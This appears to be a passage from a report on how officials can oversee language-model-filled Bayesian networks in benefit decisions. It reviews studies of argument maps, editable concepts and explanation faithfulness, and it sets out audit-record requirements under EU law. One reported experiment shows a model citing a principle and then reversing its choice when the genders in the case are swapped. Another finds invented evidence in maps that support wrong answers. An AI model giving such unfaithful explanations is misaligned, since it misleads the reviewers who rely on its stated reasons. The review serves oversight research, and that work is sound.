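What officials can do after reading the structure is a better test of insight than whether they feel well informed, because they can feel well informed by a completed network and still be unable to use it. The abilities that matter for oversight are predicting what the system will decide about a new applicant, finding a wrong entry, correcting it with the intended effect, and recognizing when not to trust the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation's effect on what people can achieve its utility, and treats this as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

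Satisfaction ratings measure none of the four. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users gave high ratings to a tool that visualizes errors in a model's reasoning, but ratings can't show how many errors they would have missed without it. Stated trust also predicts behavior poorly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers with the help of supporting information, and their trust in that information had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often they accepted the answers.

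No controlled study seems to have tested people reviewing a Bayesian network that a language model filled in. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods* compared four ways of explaining a Bayesian network's predictions, but it measured how well participants thought they understood the explanations. The evidence on performance comes from studies of argument maps and models with editable concepts, and from older experiments on people who built networks themselves.

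### Finding errors in a graph

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, compared argument maps with ordinary text in a study of 204 people. GPT-5.4 wrote an argument map for a given answer, and participants saw its contents either as an interactive graph or as text with headings and bullet points. They answered a question, read the model's reasons and could then change their answer. For five of the 15 questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

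About half of the participants worked on verbal puzzles, such as using a list of activities to work out when someone could have gone to the park. Those who saw the graph followed the model's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than those who saw the text, and they found the right answer 13 points more often when the model was wrong. The advantage came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. Reading the graph took no longer than reading the text.

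The overall gain was smaller. On the hard puzzles, people accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one about 6 percentage points more often, which could be due to chance. Four in ten of these puzzles had wrong reasons, so a 20-point drop in how often people followed them should have added 8 points. People with the graph apparently also rejected slightly more of the right answers.

The other participants solved visual pattern puzzles, and the graph made them worse at judging the model's answers. Those with the graph corrected the model's errors 23 points less often than those with the text and rejected its right answers 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues think that an abstract graph doesn't help people check claims against a picture. An official who compares entries with a scanned contribution record may face a similar problem, so each entry should link to the relevant place in the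 document.

Participants were less satisfied with the graph than with the text on the verbal puzzles, where the graph helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where the text was better. An institution that chose the format by satisfaction would have picked the worse one for both groups.

The maps for wrong answers also had visible flaws. Two coders examined a sample and found that half of these maps drew incorrect conclusions and 43% contained false or invented evidence, while maps for right answers almost never did. A reviewer would find fewer flaws in the two fillings of the benefit network that led to opposite decisions, because every entry in both was defensible.

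In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how well people find errors. Each of 125 undergraduates checked ten solutions to school math problems and had to name the step that contained the error, if there was one.

| Format | Right about whether the solution was correct | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
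|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. Finding the wrong step is therefore the more informative measure. The graph did best on it, but it also had color coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. The other interactive formats shared most of these features, and verdict accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three, so much of the improvement may have come from the shared features. The differences in time weren't significant in direct comparisons either. The paper also reports identical test statistics for all three measures, so at least two of them are probably misprints.

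### Correcting entries

The closest test of an editable scaffold used concept bottleneck models (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*). In that test, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Some participants could change any of six yes-or-no concepts and see the model's answer update.

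| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

A person who accepted every answer would have scored 80%, so people who saw the concepts scored at most three points higher than the model alone. Neither concept condition was significantly better overall than showing only the answer. Seeing the concepts did help people with the emails that the model got wrong. They classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% when they saw only the answer.

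About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. As a group, participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones for emails, and 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones for sparrows. If one concept in ten were wrong, about a fifth of the edits to emails would have been corrections, because correct concepts would far outnumber wrong ones.

Editing was associated with better answers only for the sparrows, where people were correct on 88% of the images on which they made an edit and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helps when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to check. A striped chest is easy to see, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. In the benefit example, the number of months paid is also easy to check, while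 "exceptional hardship" is partly a matter of opinion.

When the researchers excluded people who never edited, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The people who edited may just have been more careful, although excluding those who never edited made no difference for emails.

### Predicting the next decision

A reviewer who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do next, but may still not know when to follow it or notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people who saw models that worked identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People predicted a model's outputs better when it was transparent and had few inputs. They were no better at following it when they should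 have, and transparency made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

Prediction has since become a way to measure whether explanations are faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models decide cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their decisions. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculated

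gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain from an explanation is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised average accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. The gain averaged 43% on questions about diabetes but 6% on moral dilemmas.

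These results show that explanations contain usable information about how a model will treat similar cases, but not that the model reached its decision in the way it describes. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain was still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanation. The difference appeared in every model family, and the researchers attribute it to self-knowledge. But explanations from a model with access only to the case and the answer produced most of the gain.

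Some explanations were worse than none. Between 5% and 15% led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

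A model that makes such predictions is only a stand-in for a human reviewer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) used models because human predictions are slow and expensive to collect, but it kept people as the standard. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both models and people. Explanations raised the accuracy of a stronger model's predictions by about 15 points on average and a weaker model's by about 31. The accuracy of 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. On the same questions, a model's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match them half the time.

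People's confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some explanations led people to change a right prediction to a wrong one, because a persuasive detail had no bearing on the follow-up question. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions more often, largely when those predictions were wrong, and didn't meaningfully change the accuracy of people's decisions.

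These studies used free-form explanations. When a scaffold is executed outside the model, anyone can calculate the decision from the entries, so the harder task is to predict what the model will enter for a new applicant. A benefits office could test whether seeing completed networks helps its staff do this. One group would study past files with completed networks, another would study the same files with only the decisions, and both would then predict the entries and decisions for new files.

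### People who build their own networks

Older experiments show larger benefits, but the people in them reasoned without language models. These experiments tested BARD, software that guides beginners through building a Bayesian network and then does the calculations. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020), 59 people had two and a half hours for each of three difficult problems. People with BARD earned 48% of the marks for the questions asked, compared with 20% for people who had general training in probability and a blank document. The BARD group also had more initial training, three and a half hours instead of one and a half.

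*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg et al., 2020) compared teams using BARD with individuals using ordinary office software. The study began with 256 people and included five weeks of problem-solving, and about half the participants dropped out. One problem required people to lower the probability of one cause after learning that another had occurred. On the second part of that problem, teams averaged 9.8 out of 16 and individuals averaged 2.8. On the first part of a problem with overlapping evidence, the kind that BIRD tends to count twice, teams scored 5.0 out of 22 and individuals scored 2.2. The comparison can't separate the effect of the network from the effects of the teamwork, training and report templates that came with it.

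Evidence on argument mapping and trees also comes mostly from teaching. Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a one-semester course with argument mapping raised critical thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which brief training with trees that show counts instead of percentages made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent.

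Participants in the BARD experiments built the network themselves, so they had to think about every variable and link. A reviewer who receives a finished network can skip that work and may gain less from the network. The problems also stated the probabilities, so the experiments didn't test whether people can spot an incorrect one.

### How much a reviewer has to read

In the benefit network, the statute determines the eligibility table, so a reviewer has only four probabilities to check. Most networks have many more. The network in *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* has just eight variables but 99 independent probabilities. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than three hours, which is feasible only if the institution uses the same tables for every applicant.

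Sensitivity analysis can identify the probabilities that could change a decision. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) describes a related approach for doctors, which selects the most important evidence and intermediate variables and adds detail in stages. Participants in the argument-map study by Wang and colleagues rated being able to expand branches on demand as the graph's most helpful feature. But an error in a collapsed branch is easy to miss, so software should rank all the entries before it hides any.

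Precise numbers could make a result look more reliable than it is, but the direct evidence for this is weak. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested the hypothesis that gig drivers would trust estimates more when the numbers were finer-grained and less when they were given as ranges. It found no significant differences. However, drivers can compare such estimates with what happens on the job, while an official may never learn whether a refusal was correct.

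Precise figures can be meaningless, whether or not they increase trust. Potash found that rewording a question changed the answers of two current models by about 0.3 in log-odds. An entry of 0.9 could therefore just as easily have been 0.87 or 0.92, and the probability of eligibility could have been 0.63 or 0.67 instead of 0.648. The office should show "about 65%" to the official, along with the range from repeated questions, and keep the exact figures in the record.

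### What the law requires and what the record needs

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects and requires safeguards where it allows them. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the safeguards include human review and the chance to contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. For certain high-risk uses, including some decisions about public benefits, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though the act's obligations take effect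 in stages. None of these provisions requires a Bayesian network or an argument map, and giving an applicant 99 probabilities would probably not meet the court's standard.

An applicant may need only a short explanation, but a reviewer or court that wants to test it needs much more. Qiu and colleagues describe ANCHOR as providing a "traceable audit trail", but a list of factors and probabilities isn't enough to rerun a decision. For that, an office would have to keep the following:

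| Record | What a challenger can check |
|---|---|
| The file exactly as the model received it | Whether a document was missing or an irrelevant detail was visible |
| The model's version and settings | Whether the same model gives the same entries again |
| All prompts and raw answers, including repeated and rejected ones | Whether the office rescaled contradictory answers or discarded unfavorable ones |
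| The final entries and where each came from | Which numbers rest on the law, past cases, an official or the model |
| The combination rule as working code, with all costs and thresholds | Whether the decision follows from the entries |
| Every edit, with its author, reason, and old and new values | Who changed the result and by how much |

Rerunning the code should reproduce the decision exactly, but asking the model again may not, because its answers vary and its developer may have withdrawn that version. The raw answers are then the only evidence of what the model originally wrote.

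Suppose an official's edit to one entry lowers the probability of eligibility to 0.36, just above the threshold of one third, so the office still pays. A second official later lowers another entry slightly, and the office refuses. A record of only the last edit would make that small change look decisive. A full history shows that the refusal depended on both edits, and the applicant can contest either one. The office can also compare past edits with facts that emerged later to learn whether its reviewers fix more errors than they introduce.
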